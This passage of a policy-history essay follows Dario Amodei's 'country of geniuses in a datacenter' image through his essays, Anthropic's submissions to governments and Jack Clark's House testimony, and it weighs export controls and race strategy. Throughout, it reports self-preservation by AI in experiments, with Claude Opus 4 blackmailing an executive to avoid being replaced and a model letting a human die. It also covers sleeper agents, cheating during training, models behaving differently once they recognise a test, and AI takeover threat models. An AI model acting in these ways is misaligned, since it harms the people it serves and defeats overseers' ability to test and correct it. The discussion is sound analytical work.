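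| Speed of each | not part of the argument | perhaps 100 times human | 10 to 100 times human |
| Motives | hostile, by assumption | seeking control, as a result of training | aligned, by assumption |

Amodei imagines fewer copies than Karnofsky, but each is more able and much faster. His numbers and speeds are close to Cotra's, and his standard of ability is at least as high. His optimistic conclusion therefore comes almost entirely from the last row of the table, not from imagining a weaker AI than they did.

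Amodei is open about assuming that the AI is aligned. The essay describes a world in which "everything goes right", and he returns to the assumption when he discusses human constraints. The copies could get results faster by breaking laws or harming people, he writes, but an aligned AI would not want to, and if the AI is unaligned "we're back to talking about risks". In the essay, alignment makes the outcome good and is also part of the reason progress takes years, because only aligned copies would wait for a clinical trial to finish.

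The other limits would slow hostile copies too. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky's AIs need to acquire property, build factories and make military equipment before they can defeat humanity, and physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set would take them as long as anyone else. But delay matters less to them than to Amodei's biologists, because a takeover could still succeed ten years late, while people die waiting for a cure. Karnofsky expected the AIs to bide their time anyway.

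Karnofsky argued that AI could be extremely dangerous without being vastly smarter than people, provided that there was enough of it. Amodei similarly argues that it could be extremely useful. Looking back on the essay in the interview that Sozai transcribed, he doubted that a "machine God" would be much better at solving these problems than 100 million geniuses, each trained a little differently or trying a different problem. The essay had said only "millions" of copies. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do the work of 100 million people, so the two numbers may describe the same workforce, but he didn't say how he got from one to the other.

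### Where Amodei got the picture

Amodei presents the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as his own summary and gives no source for it. He does not say that he took it from the takeover literature, and neither the text nor its 29 notes name Karnofsky, Cotra, Shulman, Hanson or Bostrom. He thanks many unnamed colleagues at Anthropic for reviewing drafts, along with seven people he names, including Yglesias, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the biologist Kevin Esvelt.

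Amodei knew some of the people involved. Karnofsky was his brother-in-law, and the essay mentions that Amodei was an early donor to GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded. In the summer of 2023, a year before Amodei wrote the essay, Dwarkesh Patel asked him on his podcast about Shulman's "very detailed model" of an intelligence explosion. Amodei thought the basic logic was probably right: AI would first make researchers more productive, then match them, then contribute most of the progress. But he suspected that every detailed model was right about one thing and wrong about ten others.

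Amodei had made much of the essay's argument in earlier interviews. On the same podcast, Patel asked why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had never made a discovery by connecting two facts. Amodei said that biology in particular rewards knowing a lot of things, and that the models had enough knowledge but were not yet quite skilled enough to combine it. By June 2024 he had added the idea of running many copies of a model. Speaking to Norges Bank Investment Management, he described a model as strong as a Nobel Prize-winning scientist and named CRISPR and CAR-T as examples of what such scientists invent. He said there were probably dozens of similar discoveries "lying around", a figure he raised to hundreds in the October essay, and that a million copies of a system as knowledgeable and creative as those inventors could find them much faster.

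The June version includes the number, the ability and the application to medicine, but not the speed or the phrase "country of geniuses". It also gives a rougher timetable, in which AI becomes capable of such discoveries in two or three years and makes them within five, and regulators approve them five years after that. Amodei told the interviewer that he was pulling these numbers out of his hat, but they agree fairly well with the essay, which puts the results 7 to 12 years away if powerful AI comes early.

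The only evidence connecting the 2024 essay to those of 2022 is their resemblance. The most specific point they share is that the chips used to train a model can afterwards run a vast number of copies of it, but Ngo, Davidson and Steinhardt had all made that point in print, and anyone who runs an AI company could work it out from the computing bills. Amodei might have picked up the picture from Karnofsky in conversation, reached it independently, or both. The missing citations don't settle the question, because he had said he wanted to avoid the cultural baggage of the small community that discusses radical AI futures, which gave him a reason not to cite its literature.

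### Early readers

Many people read the essay as a change of heart, though Amodei had not changed his mind about the dangers. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI*, welcomed optimism from a scientist he had known as cautious and even gloomy. He contrasted Amodei with Sam Altman, whom he considered a salesman who often made similar predictions, in another version of the piece, e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*. Amodei's record of warnings evidently made his promises more believable.

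Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reviewed the essay carefully in *AI #86*. He liked it a lot and thought it was important to describe what people stood to gain. He was even more hopeful than Amodei about medicine, because he expected a rich society with many copies of the AI to find faster kinds of experiment. But he complained that Amodei "assumes a can opener", a reference to the joke about a starving economist on a desert island who solves the problem of opening a tin of food by assuming he has a can opener. He meant that Amodei assumed there would be a way to make AI do what people want. Mowshowitz accepted this as a thought experiment but worried that readers would take it for a forecast. He expected that, by default, nobody would find such a way in time.

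Mowshowitz's second complaint was about stability. Amodei imagines five to ten years in which powerful AI exists, the economy and governments remain recognisable, and the AI improves without outpacing human institutions. Mowshowitz found this expectation very surprising. He also quoted Paul Crowley, who thought it strange to imagine a million Nobel laureates thinking at 100 times human speed in one datacentre and then ask what happens if nothing out of science fiction follows. Cotra suggested reading the essay as a lower bound on what AI could do if the biggest risks were gone, and contrasted it with a less tame version by Shulman.

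Amodei had expected some people to find his predictions tame. In a note, he told them to "touch grass", internet slang for spending more time outdoors, and added that tameness is good for society because the pace he describes is probably near the limit of what people can absorb without extreme turbulence. As Mowshowitz pointed out, this mixes a prediction with a preference. The preference could help the prediction come true if aligned copies held themselves back when people wanted a slower pace. Amodei suggests something similar about copies refusing to break laws or harm people, but he explains why self-improving AI won't transform everything at once by appealing to diminishing returns, not restraint. If returns diminish more slowly than he thinks, the essay offers no other reason to expect the world to stay recognisable.

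Other readers found the picture itself alarming. A short post entitled *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans* asked how such minds would react if they discovered they lived in a datacentre run by less intelligent beings. It asked readers to imagine humanity discovering this about itself. Some people would probably obey out of fear of deletion, and others would secretly try to take over the datacentre, perhaps by controlling robots in the outside world. Yudkowsky had told nearly the same story in 2008, although the post does not mention him. The post also asked what would happen if criminals or a hostile group seized the building.

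The essay offers this reader little beyond its opening assumption. Amodei does not explain how people would make the copies want to work on malaria, or check that they did. He describes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, mainly as a help to neuroscience and a way to find hidden biases in AI used by courts. He also does not discuss whether such minds might have interests of their own. His working answer was Anthropic's research on risks, which the essay mentions in its second sentence and deliberately does not discuss further.

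## The phrase in statements and testimony to governments

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei discussed the country of geniuses mainly in connection with medicine. Who owns the datacentre matters fairly little there, but it matters a great deal in the essay's section on peace and government, where he proposed that democracies should get powerful AI first. Over the next nine months, he and his colleagues at Anthropic used the phrase at a summit in Paris and in addressing the White House and Congress. They used it to give governments a deadline, to argue for limits on the chips that China can buy, and to argue that governments should learn to test AI models themselves.

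### A coalition of democracies

Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy", a term he took from a paper that RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, was about to publish. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer any country that supported it a share of AI's benefits. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same offer than to compete. Amodei thought even a temporary lead would help, and he hoped democracies could turn it into a lasting one.

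The South African newspaper Daily Maverick (2024) singled out the idea of using AI to make the West "stronger and scarier" than its enemies, and found it almost convincing. In the essay, Amodei gave only a loose date for all this (2026 at the earliest) and did not ask any particular government to act by then.

In the medical sections, "country" conveys the workforce's size and talent. The word's meaning changed in the proposal, where Amodei asked which governments should have that workforce and so treated it as something with an allegiance. Who controls the workforce matters more for weapons than for medicine, because a million weapons designers help whoever instructs them, while a cure for malaria helps patients wherever it is found.

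Early in 2025 Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology, asked Amodei how rapid AI progress might translate into national power. Amodei answered with the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He said it described what all the companies were trying to build and was "very evocative for understanding the implications".

### Two worlds, depending on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step. It came close to the best American models on some tasks, at what looked like a much lower cost. Shares in Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, fell by about 17 per cent. Many people concluded that the restrictions had failed, or that advanced chips mattered less than they had thought.

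Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued the opposite. He had called for tighter controls a few weeks earlier in an article with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. The essay was out by 29 January, when the programmer Willison (2025) recommended it for its background on how AI had developed, in a weblog post also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

Amodei began with a guess that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's underlying model, V3, came out roughly a year after the American models that people compared it with, so it could be expected to cost three or four times less. He also judged it weaker than those models by a factor of about two in training cost, so a model eight times cheaper would have been normal. It was new, however, for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected saving.

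When training gets cheaper, he continued, companies spend the savings on better models rather than buying fewer chips. AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would still need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would certainly have the chips, but China would have them only if it could buy them.

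If China could get millions of chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which the United States and China both had "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar" at least for a while, with powerful AI only in the United States and allied countries. Since AI can help to make better AI, that temporary lead might become durable. He concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China. He also wanted to extend the controls to the H20, a chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell there.

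Amodei used "unipolar" to refer to one bloc of states, and he expected several companies in that bloc to have such systems. His unipolar world might therefore contain several rival "countries of geniuses", which would make it very different from Bostrom's singleton.

His figure for falling costs also shows how long the controls could hold. If China had a twentieth of the chips needed for the first such system, got no more, and benefited from the same fourfold annual gain in efficiency, it could train an equally good system a little over two years later (4 to the power 2.16 is about 20). Amodei's case for a lasting advantage depends on what the leader does with that time. Two years could be decisive if AI research speeds itself up, as Davidson and Aschenbrenner expected, but otherwise China would just reach the same point two years later.

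Amodei argued mainly from the chips needed for training, but a better argument for export controls is that chips also limit how many copies of a model a government can run. If China stole a model's parameters, it would gain the model's abilities at once but would still need chips to run copies of it. With a twentieth as many chips as the United States, it could run about a twentieth as many copies at the same speed. Better algorithms would let both countries run more copies without changing that ratio. Export controls would therefore still have some effect even after China had caught up in training.

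It is less clear that a lead in AI would quickly become a lead in arms. In 2024 Amodei explained why a country of geniuses would still have to wait for experiments, factories and human institutions. Building missiles and submarines requires all three, and Amodei counted China's industry as a strength. The leader's advantage would come first in cyberattack, intelligence and planning, where the copies can do most of the work on a computer.

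### Paris and the White House

In February 2025 governments and AI companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. He wrote that the abilities of AI would resemble "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people appearing on the global stage", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

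Most of what Amodei asked for treats AI as something that existing powers own or must manage, although a reader could take the new state, which is neither American nor Chinese, for a third power with interests of its own. He wanted democracies to govern the supply chain for chips so that authoritarian countries could not use AI to dominate the world militarily. He wanted governments to enforce openness about the safety plans that more than 16 companies had promised to follow, and to help outside evaluators measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts on its own. He also asked them to track AI's effect on employment, since the arrival of so many capable workers could be the largest change to the world's labour market in history.

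The statement does mention a danger from the AI itself. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's research had found that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals even when their training looks harmless. Such behavior would be alarming in the population of a new state, but he did not make that connection explicitly.

Also in February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a national AI plan should contain. In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) defined powerful AI by a list of properties and then offered the country of geniuses as "a useful conceptual framework". The list kept four of Amodei's original six properties, leaving out the millions of copies running at many times human speed and their ability to work separately or together. It therefore described one extremely capable worker, although the phrase refers to a whole country of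 them. Anthropic also lowered the standard slightly, from smarter than a Nobel Prize winner to "matching or exceeding" one.

The submission gave the date as "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a summary on its website, Anthropic omitted the phrase and stated the date more firmly, writing that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It attributed this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, published five months earlier, where Amodei had named 2026 only as the earliest possibility.

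Anthropic cited that date in support of several requests to the White House. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements with companies, and to give the institute classified computers and staff who understood both AI and national security. It also asked for export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip and a reduction in the number of chips that many countries could order without a licence, which was then 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million. Finally, it wanted AI companies and intelligence agencies to cooperate more closely, because anyone who stole a frontier model would benefit from chips that export controls had kept them from buying.

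Anthropic based its case for government testing on evidence about existing models. In the company's tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious, although Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a serious threat. Anthropic's own latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at some of the work involved in developing such weapons. Anthropic thought that companies should have to test for these dangers if there was evidence that the dangers were critical, but that the government first needed the means to gather that evidence.

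Anthropic also asked for 50 gigawatts of new electrical power for AI by 2027, estimating that a single training run would need about five by then. It urged the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, sound or video, and to give them AI to help. Anthropic sells such AI, so the deadline supported its sales as well as its safety policy. The chip controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Legislators therefore had reason to ask for evidence from people with less to gain, though Anthropic's interests don't make its arguments wrong.

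In April Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, on the study of what happens inside a model. He applied the same deadline to a different race, between AI's abilities and people's understanding of it. He wrote that systems equivalent to a country of geniuses might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it was basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how they worked. Anthropic aimed to be able to reliably detect most problems inside a model by 2027, which he thought might be too late.

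He asked for more research and for light rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices. He also gave a new reason for export controls. In January he had presented democracies' lead as a source of power. Now he added that if they were one or two years ahead, they could spend some of that time learning to understand their models before building stronger ones.

### Jack Clark's testimony

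On 25 June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified to the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He said that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the technology also had to be safe (Clark 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He defined powerful AI as systems far beyond those of the day, suggested thinking of it as a country of geniuses in a datacentre, and said it could be "buildable by late 2026 or early 2027".

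| Document | When powerful AI might arrive | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest, perhaps much later | a coalition of democracies that controls the supply of chips |
| Amodei on DeepSeek, January 2025 | most likely 2026 or 2027 | stronger chip controls that also cover the H20 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | control of the chip supply chain, enforced transparency, outside testing, data on jobs |
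| White House submission, March 2025 | as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | government testing, chip controls, laboratory security, electricity |
| Amodei on interpretability, April 2025 | as soon as 2026 or 2027 | research, disclosure rules, chip controls to gain time |
| Clark's testimony, June 2025 | could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027 | chip controls, money for federal testing, faster government use of AI |

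Clark introduced the phrase as "a useful conceptual framework", the same words the company had used in March. The March submission had listed four properties before the phrase, but Clark listed none, gave no number, and did not mention copies or speed. Someone who had never read Amodei's essay could reasonably have understood Clark to mean one very clever computer. Seven months later, Amodei again gave a number when he spoke of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Country of geniuses in a data center*.

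Little in Clark's testimony depends on there being many geniuses rather than one. He warned that AI that is good at biology will also be good at making biological weapons, which is true even of a single model misused by a single person. His argument against China was about values. He said that AI built under an authoritarian government would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its engineers wanted. The number of copies matters most for his request for chip controls, but he did not use it to support that request.

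He illustrated the risk of accidents with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon shut the model down and replace it. Others revealed that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to expose the affair. Models from every other major laboratory behaved similarly.

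Clark cautioned that the situation was extreme and that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in real use. The test is evidence that a capable model can act against the people it works for when it has a motive and an opportunity. It involved only one assistant, so it provides no evidence about whether many copies would act together, or even whether a second copy would have helped or reported the first.

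He concluded from it that Americans could manage this kind of risk at home, but not in China. He gave too little support for the claim that they could manage it at home. American companies had found and published the behaviour, which is a real advantage over a country where nobody reports such results. But finding a problem is only the first step in managing it, and his testimony named no method that removed the tendency.

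An appendix to the testimony gives evidence of how far current models were from genius. Anthropic had asked several of them to speed up the code that trains another AI model. The updated version of R1 achieved a median speed-up of 8.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4 achieved 200 per cent, up from about 26 per cent for an earlier version of Claude the previous October. An experienced human engineer achieved 400 per cent. This was one task among many, but it is central to AI research, and 18 months before the predicted date Anthropic's best model still fell well short of one good engineer at it.

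### What the committee took from it

The phrase appears three times in the transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Clark used it twice and a fellow witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, used it once, but no member of Congress did. Beall, who had helped to set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, credited "my friend Jack" and said that a country of geniuses might invent new ballistic missiles or missile defences and upset the military balance.

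The members already had their own images. The chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke of a space race and a new Cold War. Ritchie Torres compared the contest to the race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb, and Zach Nunn also mentioned the Manhattan Project. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and took from it the image of a "rogue AI army", which was the closest any member came to describing a vast number of AIs acting together.

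Jill Tokuda came closest to the idea of AI as a country. She asked whether a government, including the American one, that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers. Her question concerns the AI's loyalty, which neither the image of a country of geniuses nor Clark's definition addresses.

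Members responded more to the deadline and the experiments. Neal Dunn, who had read about the blackmail test, asked whether he should be worried. Clark told him not to be, because the companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model might behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that Anthropic had built such "sleeper agents" itself, and that one of its teams would need about a month to test a single outside model for this behavior. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better. The need for a month of expert work per model is a strong argument for giving the government a testing staff, but it does little to support Clark's reassurance.

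Krishnamoorthi raised a second experiment, in which a model called Alex could have saved a human named Kyle, who wanted to replace it, but let him die. Clark pointed out that this was an extreme test, then confirmed the result. (Cotra's fictional model was also called Alex, but nothing in the hearing connects the two.)

The blackmail test also led to the only discussion of AI doing AI research. Nathaniel Moran asked how the United States could benefit from automated AI research while keeping it from China. Clark answered that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. Beall thought the danger began when AI could build its own successors. Neither Clark nor Beall mentioned how many AI researchers a company could run, although that number was why the forecasters of 2023 had expected the process to go so fast.

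Clark changed the date somewhat to suit the question. When members discussed whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI, he said that extremely powerful systems would exist in about 18 months, so a federal framework was urgent. Without one, he said, the states should keep the option to act. Ro Khanna asked when the government needed agreed tests for national security risks, and Clark said ideally within a year, before powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

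Tokuda had also asked whether AI companies should help pay for the disruption they caused, noting that Amodei had floated a small tax on their revenues. In his reply, Clark used the phrase for the second time. He said that if truly powerful systems arrived in "several years", people should look at the changes with fresh eyes, and that they would need to be ready for that conversation in three or four years. That meant between mid-2028 and mid-2029, at least a year and a half after the geniuses were due. He may have meant that social effects lag behind the technology, but he put the deadline further off when asked about a tax on companies like his than when he asked for tests.

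When Moran asked for the one thing most needed to win, Clark named electricity first, then computing power, then standards for testing.

### The written answers and the chips

Two members, Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens, sent Clark further questions. Neither their questions nor his reply of 10 September, in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), contained the phrase. Clark did repeat the date when he discussed the government's recent decision to license the H20 for sale to China. He wrote that the decision would help Chinese companies during the "2026-2027 window" in which Anthropic expected very powerful AI.

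The H20 is weak at training models but good at running them, which Clark described as the stage where "models actually do useful work". He cited an estimate that it was 20 per cent better at this than the H100, which China could not legally buy, and about twice as good as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. The United States was about to sell China chips that could run more copies of a model. Clark explained the hardware in detail but did not use the image of a population of copies, although this was the document where it would have helped him most.

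Amodei had argued in January that a country might smuggle in a few tens of thousands of chips but not millions. Beall told the committee that, by one estimate, about 100,000 advanced chips worth $2 billion had reached China this way in the previous year. That is more than Amodei had allowed for but far below a million, so it supports the argument that export controls make a difference, while also showing that many chips get past them. The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence research centre, supported the controls but doubted that they would be enough, because China would get better at making its own technology.

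Anthropic had more success with its other requests. The White House published its AI plan in July, and in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* Anthropic welcomed the attention to safety testing, electricity and federal agencies' use of AI. The company said that many of the recommendations reflected its March submission, though other firms had asked for some of the same things. It added that strict export controls and rules on transparency were still missing.

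At the hearing, Khanna asked Clark whether outside checks should be mandatory for some risky systems. Clark said it was too early because people first needed to agree on the tests. By 2026, Amodei thought the time for voluntary testing had passed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aeroplane.

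He attributed the change to newer models, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find weaknesses in software had alarmed governments. But he again used the phrase as a deadline, writing that AI can go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress may take to pass a law.

### Is the race worth winning?

Amodei gave his fullest defence of the race in February 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel, on his podcast, asked him why America and China should not both have a country of geniuses. He replied that two such countries might make attack much easier than defence, so that either side could destroy the other. The pair might also be less stable than two nuclear powers. Nuclear deterrence works partly because both sides know how a war would end. If nobody knows which side's AI would win, both governments may think theirs would, which makes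 war more likely.

Patel objected that this sounded like an argument against letting anybody else have AI. Amodei said he expected the technology to spread eventually, but he wanted democracies to be in the stronger position when countries negotiated the rules. He also feared what an authoritarian government could do to its own people with such a workforce, since a surveillance state staffed by AI would not depend on officials who might refuse an order.

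The point about domestic repression is stronger because it holds even if the great powers never fight. Shulman noted in 2010 that a ruler could staff a whole police force with copies of one reliable mind. The point about war is less secure because a government that expects its rival to gain permanent superiority within two years has a reason to strike first, and Mahnken told the committee that datacentres would be targets. A policy of staying ahead may therefore create some of the instability Amodei hoped it would prevent.

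The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, had attacked the coalition strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion* in October 2024, within days of *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security, whatever one's politics. Tegmark described the race to build AI much more capable than people as a suicide race, unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He argued that nobody knows how to control such AI, so whichever country builds it first loses power to it, and so does everybody else.

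Tegmark's alternative was to build controllable AI for particular purposes, such as medicine, and to hold the industry to binding safety standards. He thought America and China could do this without trusting each other, because each government has its own reason to stop its companies from building something that would overthrow it, just as it does to regulate aircraft and drugs.

A supporter of the race will reply that China may not see the danger, or may not act on it, in which case American restraint only changes where the disaster starts. In a later post, Tegmark described a camp within AI safety that thinks this way, believing that superintelligence is inevitable and wanting its own side to build it as safely as possible. Mahnken told the committee he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk.

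The disagreement depends largely on how much safety a country gives up by hurrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a race democracies have a 50 per cent chance of building powerful AI first, and that whoever builds it has an 80 per cent chance of controlling it. Democracies then have a 40 per cent chance of both building it first and controlling it. If racing raises their chance of being first to 90 per cent but halves either side's chance of controlling the AI to 40 per cent, the chance of that outcome falls to 36 per cent, and the chance that nobody controls the AI rises from 20 per cent to 60. If racing does not reduce the chance of control, the chance of that outcome rises to 72 per cent.

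Dusty Johnson, a Republican, told Clark that safety and speed seemed to be in conflict. Clark answered that car makers had sold more cars by inventing seat belts and airbags, and that American AI would sell better if buyers could rely on it. Mahnken said "Absolutely" when asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down.

Clark's comparison fits faults that customers can see, such as inventing facts or leaking data, because companies have a strong reason to fix faults that lose them business. Tegmark worries about a model that serves its customers well until it is powerful enough not to need them, which is also the danger in Cotra's story. Customers won't pay extra for protection from that until it is too late, and a company in a hurry can skip the work of preventing it without losing sales.

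Amodei's argument from April 2025 is a better answer to Tegmark, because it accepts that safety takes time and treats the lead as a way to gain that time. It requires a lead and a leader willing to use it up. Amodei had hoped for a lead of one or two years, but Clark reported that, by Anthropic's own tests, R1 had temporarily cut the American lead over China from 18 months to six, and that the updated version was again about six months behind in most respects.

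A company that paused to study its model could fall behind an American competitor long before China caught up, and export controls do not prevent that. A government with the power to block an unsafe model could make all the American companies wait at once, so Amodei's 2026 proposal partly fixes this weakness in his 2024 proposal.

Beall had told the committee that the United States was in two races, an ordinary one with China for commercial and military advantage, and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He wanted to win the first. For the second, he suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing about safeguards, with ways to check that both sides kept to them. The phrase "country of geniuses" applies to both races, since it describes a workforce that could be a national asset or something that no nation controls. Amodei mostly argued about the first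 possibility and Tegmark about the second.

Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacked Amodei in 2026 for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a US government that, in the magazine's view, was invading and starving other countries. Even if that description of American policy is wrong, export controls give the lead to whoever governs the United States when the AI arrives, and Amodei's coalition has no means of removing a member that stops behaving like a democracy. He addressed part of this problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warning that a democratic government could also misuse powerful AI, for instance by commanding an automated army of drones that would obey unlawful orders.

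## Amodei's 2026 essay: the country as a possible enemy

At the House hearing in June 2025, Jill Tokuda asked what would happen if a government lost control of its AI and created an independent actor. Amodei took up much the same question in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on the risks of powerful AI, which he published on 26 January 2026. The title comes from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it had survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself.

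Amodei repeated his six-part definition from 2024 word for word but used it for the opposite purpose. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had asked how much good the copies could do, assuming that they wanted what people wanted, and in the 2026 essay he dropped that assumption.

### The adviser's problem

Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has, say, 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. Because AI systems run so much faster than people, the country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of the world takes. He thinks a competent adviser would report that the country is the most serious national security threat in a century, and possibly ever.

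Amodei does not explain how he arrived at 50 million. He defines the country as millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and in the thought experiment he mentions "hundreds of times" just before settling on ten. If the tenfold advantage comes on top of the 50 million, the country does as much thinking as 500 million people. But the 50 million may already allow for speed, in which case five million copies would be enough, and this fits his definition better. Either way, the adviser would have reason to worry. Kennedy's government spent 13 days on the Cuban missile crisis, and an opponent with a tenfold advantage would have had the equivalent of 130 days to plan.

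Karnofsky imagined a similar scenario in 2022, in which a hostile population of skilled humans on another planet could reach Earth only through the internet. Both he and Amodei separate what the strangers can do from what they want, but Karnofsky assumed they were hostile. He also gave his planet about as many people as Earth, because each was only as able as a good professional. Amodei's country has less than a hundredth as many people, but their genius and speed make up for their smaller number.

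The two also had different readers in mind. Karnofsky wanted to persuade people who found an AI takeover comical. Amodei's essay takes the view of a national security adviser, whose job is to assess foreign powers and who would not ignore a very strong one just because nobody had proved it hostile. Amodei does not mention Karnofsky, so this is another resemblance without documented influence.

Amodei's adviser has five worries:

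- **Autonomy.** What does the country want, and could it dominate the world through weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing?
- **Misuse for destruction.** If its people follow instructions, could terrorists use some of them?
- **Misuse for seizing power.** If a dictator or a rogue company built the country and controls it, could that owner dominate everyone else?
- **Economic disruption.** If it only trades peacefully, could it still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands?
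- **Indirect effects.** Could all the new technology change the world too quickly for it to stay stable?

These dangers cannot all be at their worst together, because some come from the country pursuing its own aims and others from it obeying whoever gives the orders. An adviser who learned that the geniuses were perfectly obedient could stop worrying about autonomy but would have more reason to worry about terrorists and dictators. This is the strongest part of the thought experiment, because no single discovery about the country's character would show that it was safe.

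### "If it chose to"

Amodei thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Like Karnofsky, he thinks the AIs could do this without bodies, and he adds that they could commandeer self-driving cars and design new robots. He covers this in two paragraphs and spends the rest of the discussion on whether the country would choose to take over.

Amodei disagrees with people who think the country could never make such a choice. They argue that developers train AI to do what people ask, and that an impulse to murder has nowhere to come from in an AI, just as it has nowhere to come from in a robot vacuum cleaner. Amodei understands this to be the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Amodei replies that developers have already seen models deceive, flatter, cheat, blackmail and develop odd obsessions. He says training a model is more like growing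 something than building it, so developers can't be sure of the result.

Others think AI models will inevitably try to seize power. They argue that a model practises a huge variety of tasks in training and that more power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and keeps seeking it in the real world at humanity's expense. Cotra's story about Alex is an argument of this kind. Amodei objects that such arguments offer a plausible story about incentives but no proof. He says they assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas Anthropic's research suggests that models absorb a great range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among those characters.

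Amodei keeps a weaker version of the pessimists' case, one that doesn't require models to have a general drive for power. He argues that models behave strangely for many reasons, and that some of this behaviour will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model trained on many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect that it should rebel. It might also decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players.

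His best example comes from an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but left it able to. After it cheated, it behaved as though it were a bad person and became destructive in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the environments, so cheating no longer implied anything about its character. Few people would have predicted either the problem or the solution, so the experiment supports Amodei's claim that training is unpredictable, but it gives much less support to the idea that a population of models might try to conquer the world.

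Testing may not settle the matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and when researchers altered another model's internal workings to make it treat a test as real, the model behaved worse. Amodei also doubts that rival AIs would keep each other in check, since companies use similar training methods, which may all fail in the same way. This is a better reply than Karnofsky's because it gives a reason to expect trouble in several companies' models at once. But two models can both act against their makers and still work against each other.

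Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk, though not inevitable or even probable "from first principles". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused him of attacking a caricature of people who are more worried than he is. The criticism is partly fair. Cotra, for example, had called takeover only more likely than not, and on assumptions that she mostly didn't share. Showing that takeover isn't certain doesn't rebut someone who puts the chance at 60 per cent. Amodei's argument against "probable" is mainly that predictions about AI from first principles have often failed, but those failures should also lower anyone's confidence that training will go well.

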